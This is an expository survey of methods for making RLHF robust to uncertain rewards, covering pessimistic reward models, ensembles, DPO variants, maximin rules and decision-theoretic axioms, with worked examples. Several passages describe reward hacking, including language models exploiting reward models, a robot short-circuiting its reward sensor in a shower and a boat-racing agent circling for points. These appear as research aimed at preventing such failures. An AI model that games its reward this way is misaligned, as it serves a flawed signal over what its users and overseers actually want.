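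Zhu and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can keep choosing bad answers no matter how many comparisons it is fitted to. Their example has one prompt and four answers, and the true weights on the first two features are −1 and 0.1. A third feature is zero for every answer, so its weight of 0.9 serves only to make the weights sum to zero.

| Answer | First two features | True reward | Comparisons |
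|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | n − 1, all with answer 2 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 | n |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1, with answer 2 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | none |

Answer 4 is the best, but answer 2 has about a 27% chance of winning its single comparison with answer 3. If it does, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a positive weight and selects answer 1 or 2, for a loss of at least 1 relative to answer 4. Further comparisons between answers 1 and 2 cannot correct the mistake, because both have the first feature. The average loss is therefore at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

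With v = 0, the pessimistic planner's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Answer 4's score depends only on the second weight, which n − 1 comparisons estimate well, while the scores of answers 1 and 2 also depend on the poorly known first weight. Zhu and colleagues simulated this example with 10 to 500 comparisons, running 100 simulations for each number. Maximum likelihood continued to produce bad choices, while the pessimistic planner's loss fell towards zero. These results confirm the proof but don't show how often real preference data have this structure.

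The result also depends on v. Setting v to zero is the same as using the features of answer 3 as the reference. If the designer uses the features of answer 2 instead, then with enough data the pessimistic planner picks answer 1 and loses 1, whichever way the single comparison went. This happens because answer 1's gain over answer 2 is the second weight, which is positive and well estimated, while the gains of answers 3 and 4 depend on the first weight, and one comparison cannot rule out that this weight is positive. The paper's rule of thumb, which sets v to the most common feature vector in the data, leads to this choice because answer 2 takes part in every comparison. The general guarantee still holds for this v, but it includes the distance between v and the best policy's features, which is now too large for the guarantee to be useful.

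### Ensembles of reward models

A large neural network has too many weights for anyone to compute such a set exactly. A common substitute is to train several reward models and combine their scores. According to Hahami and colleagues, Coste and colleagues introduced three ways to combine them in 2023: taking the average, taking the minimum, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. The ensembles had 3 to 10 models, and the two cautious rules, the minimum and the variance penalty, reduced reward hacking.

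Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules are limits or approximations of the soft minimum. Developers usually penalize the language model, with some weight β, for moving away from its starting point. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting the multiplier on the variance, which Coste and colleagues had tuned by hand, to 1/(2β). This leaves one fewer setting to tune, but they acknowledge that the two penalties have different roles and that they linked the two for simplicity.

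Small ensembles give poor estimates of uncertainty. With five members and normally distributed scores, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71% of its true value. Training can also blur important differences in preference strength, because the data usually record only which answer won, so a preference held with 51% confidence looks the same as one held with 99% confidence.

Combining models protects against an error only if at least one model does not share it. Suppose each of five models has a 20% chance of overrating a certain bad answer. The minimum is too high only when all five overrate it, which happens 0.03% of the time if their errors are independent and 20% of the time if the errors all come from a common source. Length is a plausible common source, because if people tend to prefer longer answers in the training data, every model can learn to reward length for its own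 sake. Eisenstein and colleagues, also in 2023, found that ensembles helped but that their members could share such failures. Hahami and colleagues also cite them for the finding that the minimum can do worse than the average when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

### Making the reward model pessimistic

A developer can also search for a pessimistic reward model during training, rather than combining finished ones. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), an opponent chooses the reward model that minimizes the sum of two terms, the model's prediction loss and the return the model assigns to the policy. This set of hypotheses has no fixed cutoff for fit, so the opponent can choose a reward model that fits the comparisons badly if it lowers the policy's return enough to offset the higher loss.

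They turn this problem into direct preference optimization (DPO) with one added term. DPO trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and the added term rewards the language model for imitating good answers, such as the winners in the data. In their example, answers a, b and c have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the data consist of one comparison, in which a beats b. DPO's loss is lowest whenever b has zero probability, however the rest is divided between a and c, so the trained model could give c, the worst answer, half the time. With the imitation term, it always gives a.

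Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, keep an explicit reward model. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and adjusts it to minimize

[V_r(π_r) − V_r(π_ref)] + β · L(r).

Here V_r is a policy's average score under the reward model r, and L(r) is r's prediction loss on the comparisons. The policy π_r draws n answers from a language model and keeps the one that r scores highest, while π_ref is a fixed reference policy trained to imitate the answers in the data. Training thus fits r to the comparisons while keeping π_r's lead over π_ref in average score as small as possible.

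Subtracting the reference policy's score cancels the free constants, because both policies answer the same prompts. Without this subtraction, training could reduce the objective by lowering all scores equally, which would leave the prediction loss and the language model's best answers unchanged.

Xu and colleagues tested PET on summarizing online posts, using networks of about a billion parameters. A larger language model judged how often the trained model's summary was better than one written by a person. The distance in the table is the trained model's KL divergence from the reference policy, a standard measure of how far the model has moved from that policy.

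| Reward model | Win rate with a penalty on distance | Distance | Win rate without the penalty | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the penalty, training on the ordinary reward model ended in severe reward hacking, which PET prevented. But the best result with PET was only 0.6 percentage points above the standard method with its penalty. The gain was larger when the language model drew several answers and kept the highest-scoring one. With 64 draws, the win rate was 39.2% with the pessimistic reward model and 32.0% with the ordinary one.

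On a second task, writing positive film reviews, the same classifier supplied both the training preferences and the final score, so the researchers knew the true reward. PET scored 98.3, compared with 95.0 for DPO, the best of the other methods. The method of Liu, Lu and colleagues, which adds an imitation term, scored below plain DPO on both tasks, with 34.0% against 38.8% on summaries and 93.5 against 95.0 on reviews. They had reported an improvement over DPO with larger models and other data, so the imitation term's benefit seems to depend on the setting.

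The model trained on PET's rewards moved far from the reference instead of freezing. PET penalises hypotheses for prediction loss, so a hypothesis that favours the reference can lose its influence if it fits the comparisons badly.

Other methods penalize unusual answers directly. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measure how far an answer lies from the starting model's typical answers in the reward model's internal representation, relative to how much those answers normally vary. Across 4 language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model were consistently outliers. Miao and colleagues prove that penalizing this distance is equivalent to a pessimistic objective. The penalty resembles that of Zhu and colleagues with v set to the average features of the starting model's answers, so the method defaults to those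 answers when the evidence is weak.

### An ensemble that centres its members

In DPO the free constant appears explicitly. A language model π trained in this way has an implied reward of

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x),

where π_ref is the starting model and Z(x) is a number that depends only on the prompt. Z(x) is hard to compute, but it cancels in every comparison between two answers to x, so DPO never needs it. It no longer cancels when a developer takes the minimum over several models.

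Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, deal with this in a method called PEPO. They split the comparisons into L separate parts and train one model on each. For each prompt, they then subtract a member's average implied reward over the answers in the other members' data, and take the minimum. The reference point is thus the average answer in the data. (The printed formula multiplies by the number of answers where an average would divide by it, presumably by mistake.)

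The final model's probability for an answer is proportional to the lowest probability that any member gives it after centring. Here is an example with two members that need no correction:

| Answer | Member 1 | Member 2 | Lower of the two | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Second | 20% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Third | 10% | 60% | 10% | 25% |

The second answer becomes the most likely, although neither member ranks it first. If centring instead divides all of member 1's values by 4, the lower values are 10%, 5% and 2.5%, and the first answer gets 57% of the final probability. The constant can therefore determine which answer users see most often.

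For a prompt that is not in the training data, there are no answers to average over, so the correction has no effect. The members' probabilities still sum to one, which amounts to using the log normalizer as the reference, one of the options considered for inverse reward design. The method is therefore still well defined without further centring, but its reference point is no longer the average answer in the data.

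Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data cover well, whereas the known guarantees for DPO require the data to cover the answers of every possible policy. The proof assumes a finite list of prompts and answers. It also requires L, the number of members, to be at least 3.5 times the logarithm of |X||A|²/δ, where |X| and |A| are the numbers of prompts and answers and δ is the allowed chance of failure. With 1,000 prompts, 10 answers and δ = 0.05, L must be at least 51.

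The experiments used far fewer members. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two or three members were enough to stop the late decline that DPO showed. In two of the three models, adding more members made the results worse because each had less data to learn from. The large experiments also combined the members' probabilities one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which is faster than the exact method but only approximates it. So the theorem supports the idea, but it doesn't cover the models the researchers tested.

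The next table gives win rates against the starting model, with each method at its best point in training. χ²PO is a variant of DPO with a stronger penalty for diverging from the starting model.

| Starting model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The margins are well above the standard errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points. But PEPO is the only ensemble in the table, so part of its lead could come from combining several models rather than from taking the minimum.

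The exact method's acceptance rate also measures how much the members disagree. The method draws an answer from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest value any member gives that answer divided by the drawing member's own value. It accepts fewer draws when the members disagree more, and in the first example it accepts 40%. Barla and colleagues suggest that the model could reply "I do not know" after too many rejections, which would give it a default like the robot's Wait.

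### When the reward models belong to different groups

People also disagree with each other, and a single reward model hides this. Methods such as MaxMin-RLHF therefore train a reward model for each group of users and maximize the return of the worst-off group. This is a maximin objective, so the zero point and scale of each group's reward model help determine which group counts as worst off.

Suppose two groups compare brief and detailed answers with those of the starting model, whose score is set to zero for both groups.

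| Answers | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 2, choosing more consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Detailed | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

With the first two columns, the max-min language model gives detailed answers 29% of the time, which makes the groups' average scores equal. Now suppose that Group 2's members have the same preferences but choose more carefully. They make fewer mistakes, so the Bradley-Terry model triples their scores. The language model now gives detailed answers 77% of the time, so Group 2, which prefers brief answers, gets fewer of them because its members were more careful. How much this matters in practice depends on how much noise levels differ between real groups.

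Disagreement within a group has a similar effect to carelessness. If half of a group strongly prefers brief answers and the other half strongly prefers detailed ones, the group as a whole chooses each about half the time. Its reward model then scores them almost equally, so the planner can't distinguish this group from one with no preference.

The result also depends on the zero point of each group's scores. If we subtract 5 from all of Group 1's scores, they fit its choices just as well, but Group 1 is now always the worst off, so the language model gives only detailed answers. Setting the starting model's score to zero for every group fixes the zero point, but "worst off" then means having gained least from training. The planner favours that group even if the starting model already served it better than any other.

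Pruning a group also differs from pruning a reward hypothesis, because every group's preferences are real, while at most one reward hypothesis is correct. A planner that drops a hypothesis with a probability of 0.1% accepts a small risk of being wrong about the user, whereas dropping a group that makes up 0.1% of users guarantees that it ignores those people.

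## Is there a principled way to choose the set of reward hypotheses?

A designer who wants to defend a hypothesis set might look to principles of rational choice. Since the early 1950s, mathematicians and economists have studied such principles by stating conditions that a sensible decision rule should meet, then proving which rules meet them.

### Milnor's axioms

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, used this approach to compare rules for choosing without probabilities. His axioms apply to tables like the robot's, with options as rows and hypotheses as columns. Three of them matter most here:

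- Column linearity: adding a constant to every return in one column does not change the choice.
- Column duplication: adding a copy of an existing column does not change the choice.
- Row adjunction: adding an option does not change how the rule ranks the old ones.

| Rule | Column linearity | Column duplication | Row adjunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | no | yes | yes |
| Minimax regret | yes | yes | no |
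| Equal-weight averaging | yes | no | yes |

Lowering A's returns by 100 made the maximin robot take the Shortcut, and adding the race made the regret robot take it too. Equal-weight averaging over A and B gives the Detour 4 and the Shortcut −5, so the robot takes the Detour. If the designer lists A five times, the Shortcut's average rises to 5 and the robot takes it instead. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) describes an investor who makes the same mistake by splitting one state of the economy in two according to whether there is life on Mars. The investor then changes investments on learning that there is none.

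TU Delft's lecture slides *Games Against Nature* (2010) call column linearity "bonus invariance", because a bonus you receive whatever you do shouldn't affect your choice. The slides treat row adjunction as the most important of the three for their field and column duplication as unimportant, so they favour equal weights. Column duplication matters more to a robot's designer, who can split a hypothesis into any number of versions.

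No rule satisfies all three axioms if it also ranks the options consistently and meets two harmless-looking conditions, symmetry and strong domination. Symmetry requires that renaming the options or hypotheses not change the ranking. Strong domination requires the rule to prefer an option that is better under every hypothesis.

We can see why by adding a careful crossing that returns 11 under A and −3 under B. Column linearity lets us subtract 4 from A's column and add 3 to B's.

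| Option | A | B | A, less 4 | B, plus 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 4 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Careful crossing | 11 | −3 | 7 | 0 |

Swapping the names of A and B now turns the Detour's row into the careful crossing's row, so by symmetry the two options are equally good. The careful crossing is better than the Shortcut under both hypotheses, so the Detour must be better than the Shortcut too. By row adjunction, the Detour was already better than the Shortcut before we added the careful crossing.

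The argument works for any two options and always favours the one whose returns have the higher sum. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, states Milnor's theorem for any number of hypotheses, which says that equal-weight averaging is the only rule that satisfies these axioms without column duplication. Since equal-weight averaging fails column duplication, no rule satisfies all of the axioms.

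Some of the rules in earlier sections avoid this result by giving up symmetry. An averaging planner with a posterior treats hypotheses differently from one another, and can satisfy column duplication if the copies split the original's probability between them. Maximin over gains relative to Wait treats Wait differently from the other options. It satisfies all three axioms as long as Wait remains the reference, but the axioms don't determine which option should be the reference.

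### How the axioms lead to the worst case

Milnor also derived maximin by dropping column linearity and adding two other conditions. Continuity rules out sudden reversals when returns change slightly. Convexity requires that if two options are equally good, tossing a coin to choose between them is at least as good as either.

Before convexity comes in, the other axioms already remove most of the information in the table. Arrow and Hurwicz proved that under similar axioms the choice depends only on each option's worst and best returns. Convexity then removes the best return, as this example shows:

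| Option | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Y | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Coin toss between X and Y | 0 | 4 | 4 |

X and Y are equally good by symmetry, so the coin toss is at least as good as X. Both have a worst return of 0, but the best return is 8 for X and 4 for the coin toss. Lowering the best return from 8 to 4 therefore does no harm, and by the same argument neither does lowering it to 2, then 1, and so on. By continuity, the best return doesn't matter.

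Without convexity, the axioms also allow the Hurwicz rule, which weights an option's best return by α and its worst by 1 − α. The robot would then score the Shortcut at 30α − 20 and take it when α is above 0.8. So Milnor's case for planning for the worst depends on assuming that a coin toss between two equally ranked options is at least as good as either one, which a designer could reasonably reject.

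Maximin can also violate domination when the hypothesis set is infinite. *Characterizing cautious choice* (Mosquera, Borm and colleagues, 2008) gives an example in which every option is a maximin choice, even though each is worse in every state than some other option. The robot faces a mild version of this problem when its set contains every positive multiple of A and B, because the Detour then only ties with Wait. Mosquera and colleagues accept such results because they regard cautious choice as an attempt to avoid disaster rather than to find the best option.

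### Returns that never overlap

Symmetry is a stronger assumption than it looks, because swapping the second and third columns in the last table assumes that a return of 8 is possible, and equally good, under both hypotheses. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, study the case where different states allow different returns.

| Option | First state | Second state |
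|---|---|---|
| First option | 0 | 20 |
| Second option | 1 | 10 |

Maximin picks the second option, because 1 is more than 0. Suppose the only possible returns are 0 and 1 in the first state, and 10, 20 and 25 in the second. Every return in the second state is then higher than every return in the first, so maximin ignores the second state. A rule that ignores the first state and applies maximin to the second would pick the first option instead. Puppe and Schlag show that this rule satisfies all of Milnor's axioms for maximin. Symmetry is the only axiom that compares returns in different states, and it has no effect here because the two states have no possible returns in common.

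If all five returns are possible in both states, symmetry applies again. An option that returns 10 and 25 must then be as good as one that returns 25 and 10, so the planner can't ignore either state. Puppe and Schlag prove that maximin is again the only rule when the ranges overlap, if the rule also satisfies C-independence. Under this axiom, mixing every option with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, doesn't change the ranking.

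The ranges of returns have to overlap at more than a single point. Suppose A and C are the only hypotheses, and the only possible returns are those in the robot's table. A's returns run from 0 to 10 and C's from −1 to 0, so they meet only at zero. The axioms then allow both a robot that ignores C and takes the Shortcut and a robot that ignores A and waits. So setting Wait's return to zero under every hypothesis doesn't by itself make the ranges overlap enough.

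Under hypothesis D, where the medicine is urgently needed, every return is lower than any return under A or B, so D alone made the maximin robot take the Shortcut. If no higher return is possible under D, the axioms are as consistent with leaving D out and taking the Detour as they are with keeping it. Leaving D out could still be wrong, since a late delivery could do real harm, but the axioms can't justify letting D alone decide the route.

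If D allows better returns in other situations, such as when the medicine arrives on time, the ranges could overlap, and the argument for maximin would apply again. But whether they overlap depends on D's zero point. Lowering A's returns by 100 puts them entirely below B's without changing anything about the user.

Minimax regret has the same weakness. Puppe and Schlag find that its axioms also allow a planner to ignore either the good states or the bad ones when their ranges don't overlap, even though minimax regret subtracts returns only within a state.

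### When every shift and scale is arbitrary

Suppose the designer decides that no zero point or scale has any meaning and looks for a rule that depends on neither. Social choice theory studies the same problem with people in place of hypotheses. Each person's wellbeing has its own arbitrary zero and unit, and society needs a ranking of the options. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, sets out four conditions from Kenneth Arrow's work. For reward hypotheses, they are:

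- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a consistent ranking whatever returns the hypotheses give.
- Independence: the ranking of two plans depends only on the returns of those two plans.
- Pareto: if one plan is better than another under every hypothesis, the rule ranks it higher.
- Non-dictatorship: no single hypothesis settles every strict preference regardless of the others.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four conditions if it uses only each person's ranking of the options. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring wellbeing numerically doesn't help if each person's zero and unit are arbitrary.

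Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, give a short proof that Sen's case reduces to Arrow's. By independence, the rule compares two plans using only two numbers from each hypothesis. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order. For example, B gives the Detour 4 and the Shortcut −20. Dividing by 24 and adding 23/6 changes these to 4 and 3, which still rank the Detour above the Shortcut but no longer reflect the size of the damage.

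If the rule must also treat A and B alike, a contradiction follows. We can shift and scale the returns so that the Shortcut gets 1 under A and 0 under B, while the Detour gets 0 under A and 1 under B. Swapping the names of the hypotheses then exchanges the two plans' returns, so the rule must rank the plans equally. The careful crossing is also better than the Detour under A and worse under B, so the same argument shows that the rule must rank those two equally. The rule therefore ranks the Shortcut and the careful crossing equally, which violates the Pareto condition because the careful crossing is better under both hypotheses.

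Majority voting across the hypotheses doesn't avoid the problem. In the earlier example, North ranks above South under two of the three hypotheses, South ranks above Middle under two, and Middle ranks above North under two. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle, which violates unrestricted domain.

### What each repair gives up

Every repair in the earlier sections either breaks one of these conditions or treats some shifts or scales as meaningful.

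| Rule | Condition it gives up | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | None of the four | Shift and scale of every hypothesis |
| Maximin over gains relative to Wait | Independence, because Wait affects other comparisons | Scales, and that Wait is a suitable zero |
| Minimax regret | Independence, because the best option affects other comparisons | Scales |
| Range or variance normalization | Independence, because other options set the scale | Which options to count |
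| Averaging | None of the four | Scales and probabilities |
| Pruning to one hypothesis | Non-dictatorship | Which hypothesis to keep |

Pruning that leaves several hypotheses doesn't avoid the problem, because the planner still has to compare the ones that remain.

A robot could also do without a complete ranking of plans and leave its reference only for a plan that is better under every hypothesis. This rule doesn't require any scales. It permits the Detour when the set contains A and B, but if two plans are both better than waiting, it doesn't determine which to choose.

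The designer could also multiply together a plan's gains over Wait under each hypothesis, as in John Nash's theory of bargaining. Rescaling B multiplies every plan's product by the same factor, so the best plan stays the same. The method works only for plans with positive gains under every hypothesis, so it gives up unrestricted domain. The product also depends on how many copies of a hypothesis the designer lists.

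The available rules depend on what a designer can compare. According to Roberts, if only differences in wellbeing are comparable between people, the four conditions lead to weighted sums, the counterpart of averaging. If only levels are comparable and the rule treats everyone alike, it must depend only on the wellbeing of the person at a fixed position in the ranking, such as the worst-off or second worst-off. Requiring that people with lower wellbeing get at least as much weight as others then means the rule must use the worst-off person. This requirement expresses fairness between people, but it is harder to defend between hypotheses, because at most one hypothesis is right and a good return under a false one benefits nobody.

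Roberts also distinguishes meaningless comparisons from those that are meaningful but unknown. If the scales are only unknown, a rough idea of them may be enough. In Sen's example of the burning of Rome, we can be confident that Nero gained less than all the other Romans together lost, without measuring anyone's wellbeing exactly.

In the robot example, let s be the correct scale of B relative to the table, and suppose A and B are equally probable. Compared with the Detour, the Shortcut gains 6 under A and loses 24s under B, so the Detour is better on average whenever s is above 1/4. The designer therefore needs to know only that the damage in the table is less than four times its correct value. This is much easier to defend than an exact scale, but it settles the choice only because 24 is so much larger than 6.

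### Three grounds for a hypothesis set

After settling the shifts and scales, the designer still has to decide which hypotheses to include in the set. The most obvious principle is to include every reward that is consistent with the evidence. Two designers with the same data and the same model of how people behave would then get the same set, and neither could remove a hypothesis just because it was inconvenient.

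But without assumptions about how people turn wishes into actions, every reward function fits the data. Even with such assumptions, the data can't limit how bad damage to an unfamiliar surface might be.

Choosing the set on this ground also does not determine which decision rule to use. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports a consensus among decision theorists that choices should respect dominance, and says the hard part is choosing among the undominated options, such as the Detour and the Shortcut.

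The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent offer a more precise standard. They start from a baseline model and guard against alternatives that are hard to tell apart from it statistically with the available data. They measure this difficulty by how often a statistician would pick the wrong model if the two were equally likely beforehand.

Suppose that under the baseline, a user prefers one answer to another 73% of the time, and under the alternative, the user is indifferent. The statistician would be wrong about 22% of the time after 10 comparisons and about 4% of the time after 50. If the designer keeps alternatives with an error rate of at least 10%, this one stays in the set after 10 comparisons but not after 50. The designer still has to choose the cutoff, but it has a clear meaning, and the set shrinks as evidence comes in.

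This standard suits models that predict observable quantities such as prices or income, because large errors in them eventually show up in the data. A large error in a reward may never show up. B and B plus 100 predict the same choices, so the statistician's error rate stays at 50% no matter how much data there is. The same is true of two rewards that differ only on a surface the user has never discussed. The standard would admit every such reward, however extreme, so the designer still has to limit the set in those directions by some other means.

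The last approach treats the set as a description of the decision-maker's caution. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if they held a set of probability distributions and maximized the lowest expected utility across it. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) lists these axioms, including C-independence (there called certainty-independence). On one reading, the set describes the person's attitude toward uncertainty rather than what the evidence supports.

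A designer could work out such a set from a few choices. Suppose the designer is indifferent between the Detour, with its sure return of 4, and a crossing that returns 10 under A and −2 under B. If q is the probability of B, the crossing's expected return is 10 − 12q, which equals 4 at q = 0.5, so the highest probability of B in the designer's set is 50%. If the designer is also indifferent between a sure return of 2 and a plan that returns 0 under A and 10 under B, the lowest probability of B is 20%. With this range, the Shortcut's lowest expected return is −5, so the robot takes the Detour.

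The method can extend judgements about easy cases to harder ones, but it can't correct the judgements it starts from. A designer who already prefers the Detour to waiting, despite C, has ruled out a set that would make the robot wait. The method also assumes that the designer can compare returns under A with returns under B, so it can't provide the missing scales. And it should arguably reflect the user's caution rather than the designer's, since the user's surface is at risk.

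### Why the set can't include everything

A designer who distrusts all these grounds might include every possible reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove that this leaves the agent with almost no basis for choosing its actions. Their agent sees a reward at each step, but a faulty sensor or a mistaken supervisor may have changed it. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward.

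One theorem shows that if the set contains every possible true reward function with values between 0 and 1, and every way of corrupting it, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each reward R with its mirror image, 1 − R. For each pair, the set contains corruptions that make the observed rewards identical, so the agent behaves the same way in both worlds. Suppose it acts for T steps and earns a true total of G in the first world. In the mirror world it then earns T − G. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn in the first world. The agent's regrets are

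M − G in the first world and (T − m) − (T − G) = G − m in the mirror world.

These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. The worst policy's regret is largest in the world where that gap is widest, and there it equals M − m, which gives the factor of one half.

In the shower example, the robot could stand in the shower or bake cakes, but the reward for either may be false. Maximin can't choose between them either, because the set includes the hypothesis that the true reward is zero everywhere. Every policy's worst-case return is therefore zero, so all policies tie.

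In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt and colleagues therefore restrict where errors can occur. They assume that the rewards in some safe states are correct and that at most a fixed number of the other states are corrupt. All their positive results depend on this assumption, but it isn't always enough. They also describe a set of reward hypotheses in which at most two states are corrupt, good states are plentiful, and the agent can move freely. An agent that maximizes the expected true reward can still have almost the highest possible regret per step, because it has no way to learn which states are corrupt. It helps if the agent can get information about a state from elsewhere, such as a person's evaluation of the shower made outside it.

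### A set that leaves out the true reward

Restricting the set creates the opposite risk, that it excludes the true reward. The worst return over the set then guarantees nothing about the true return. A robot whose set contains only A takes the Shortcut with a supposed guarantee of 10, but gets −20 if B is true. A guarantee remains only if the true reward is close to a hypothesis in the set. If every policy's true return is at most η below its return under some hypothesis in the set, the guarantee falls by at most η.

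One natural restriction is to assume that the true reward is never more than ε away from the observed one. Everitt and colleagues consider this and point out that all their examples violate it. In one, an agent in a boat-racing game earned a high observed reward by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, but it lost every race, so its true reward was close to zero.

Suppose the set contains every reward that gives each plan a return within ε of its return under A. Making ε larger doesn't solve the problem.

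| ε | Wait, worst | Detour, worst | Shortcut, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | −1 | 5 |
| 30 | −30 | −26 | −20 |

At ε = 30 the set includes B, but the robot still takes the Shortcut, because the larger set lowers every plan's worst return by the same amount. If the designer fixes Wait at zero, the robot takes the Shortcut when ε is below 10 and waits when ε is above 10. It never takes the Detour, which was the sensible choice when the set contained only A and B.

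The designer would do better to specify which returns are uncertain. If only the Shortcut's return can vary, its worst return is 10 − ε, and the robot takes the Detour whenever ε exceeds 6. The robot makes the same choice whether ε is 7 or 7,000, so the designer can allow for extreme damage without stopping the robot. But the designer has to know that the Detour is safe. If the Detour disturbs someone the designer has forgotten about, the true reward is outside the set again.

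If a user's choices are very unlikely under every hypothesis in the set, the designer has probably left something out. But a missing hypothesis that differs from A only on an unfamiliar surface fits the earlier choices exactly as well as A, so a good fit is no evidence that the set is complete.
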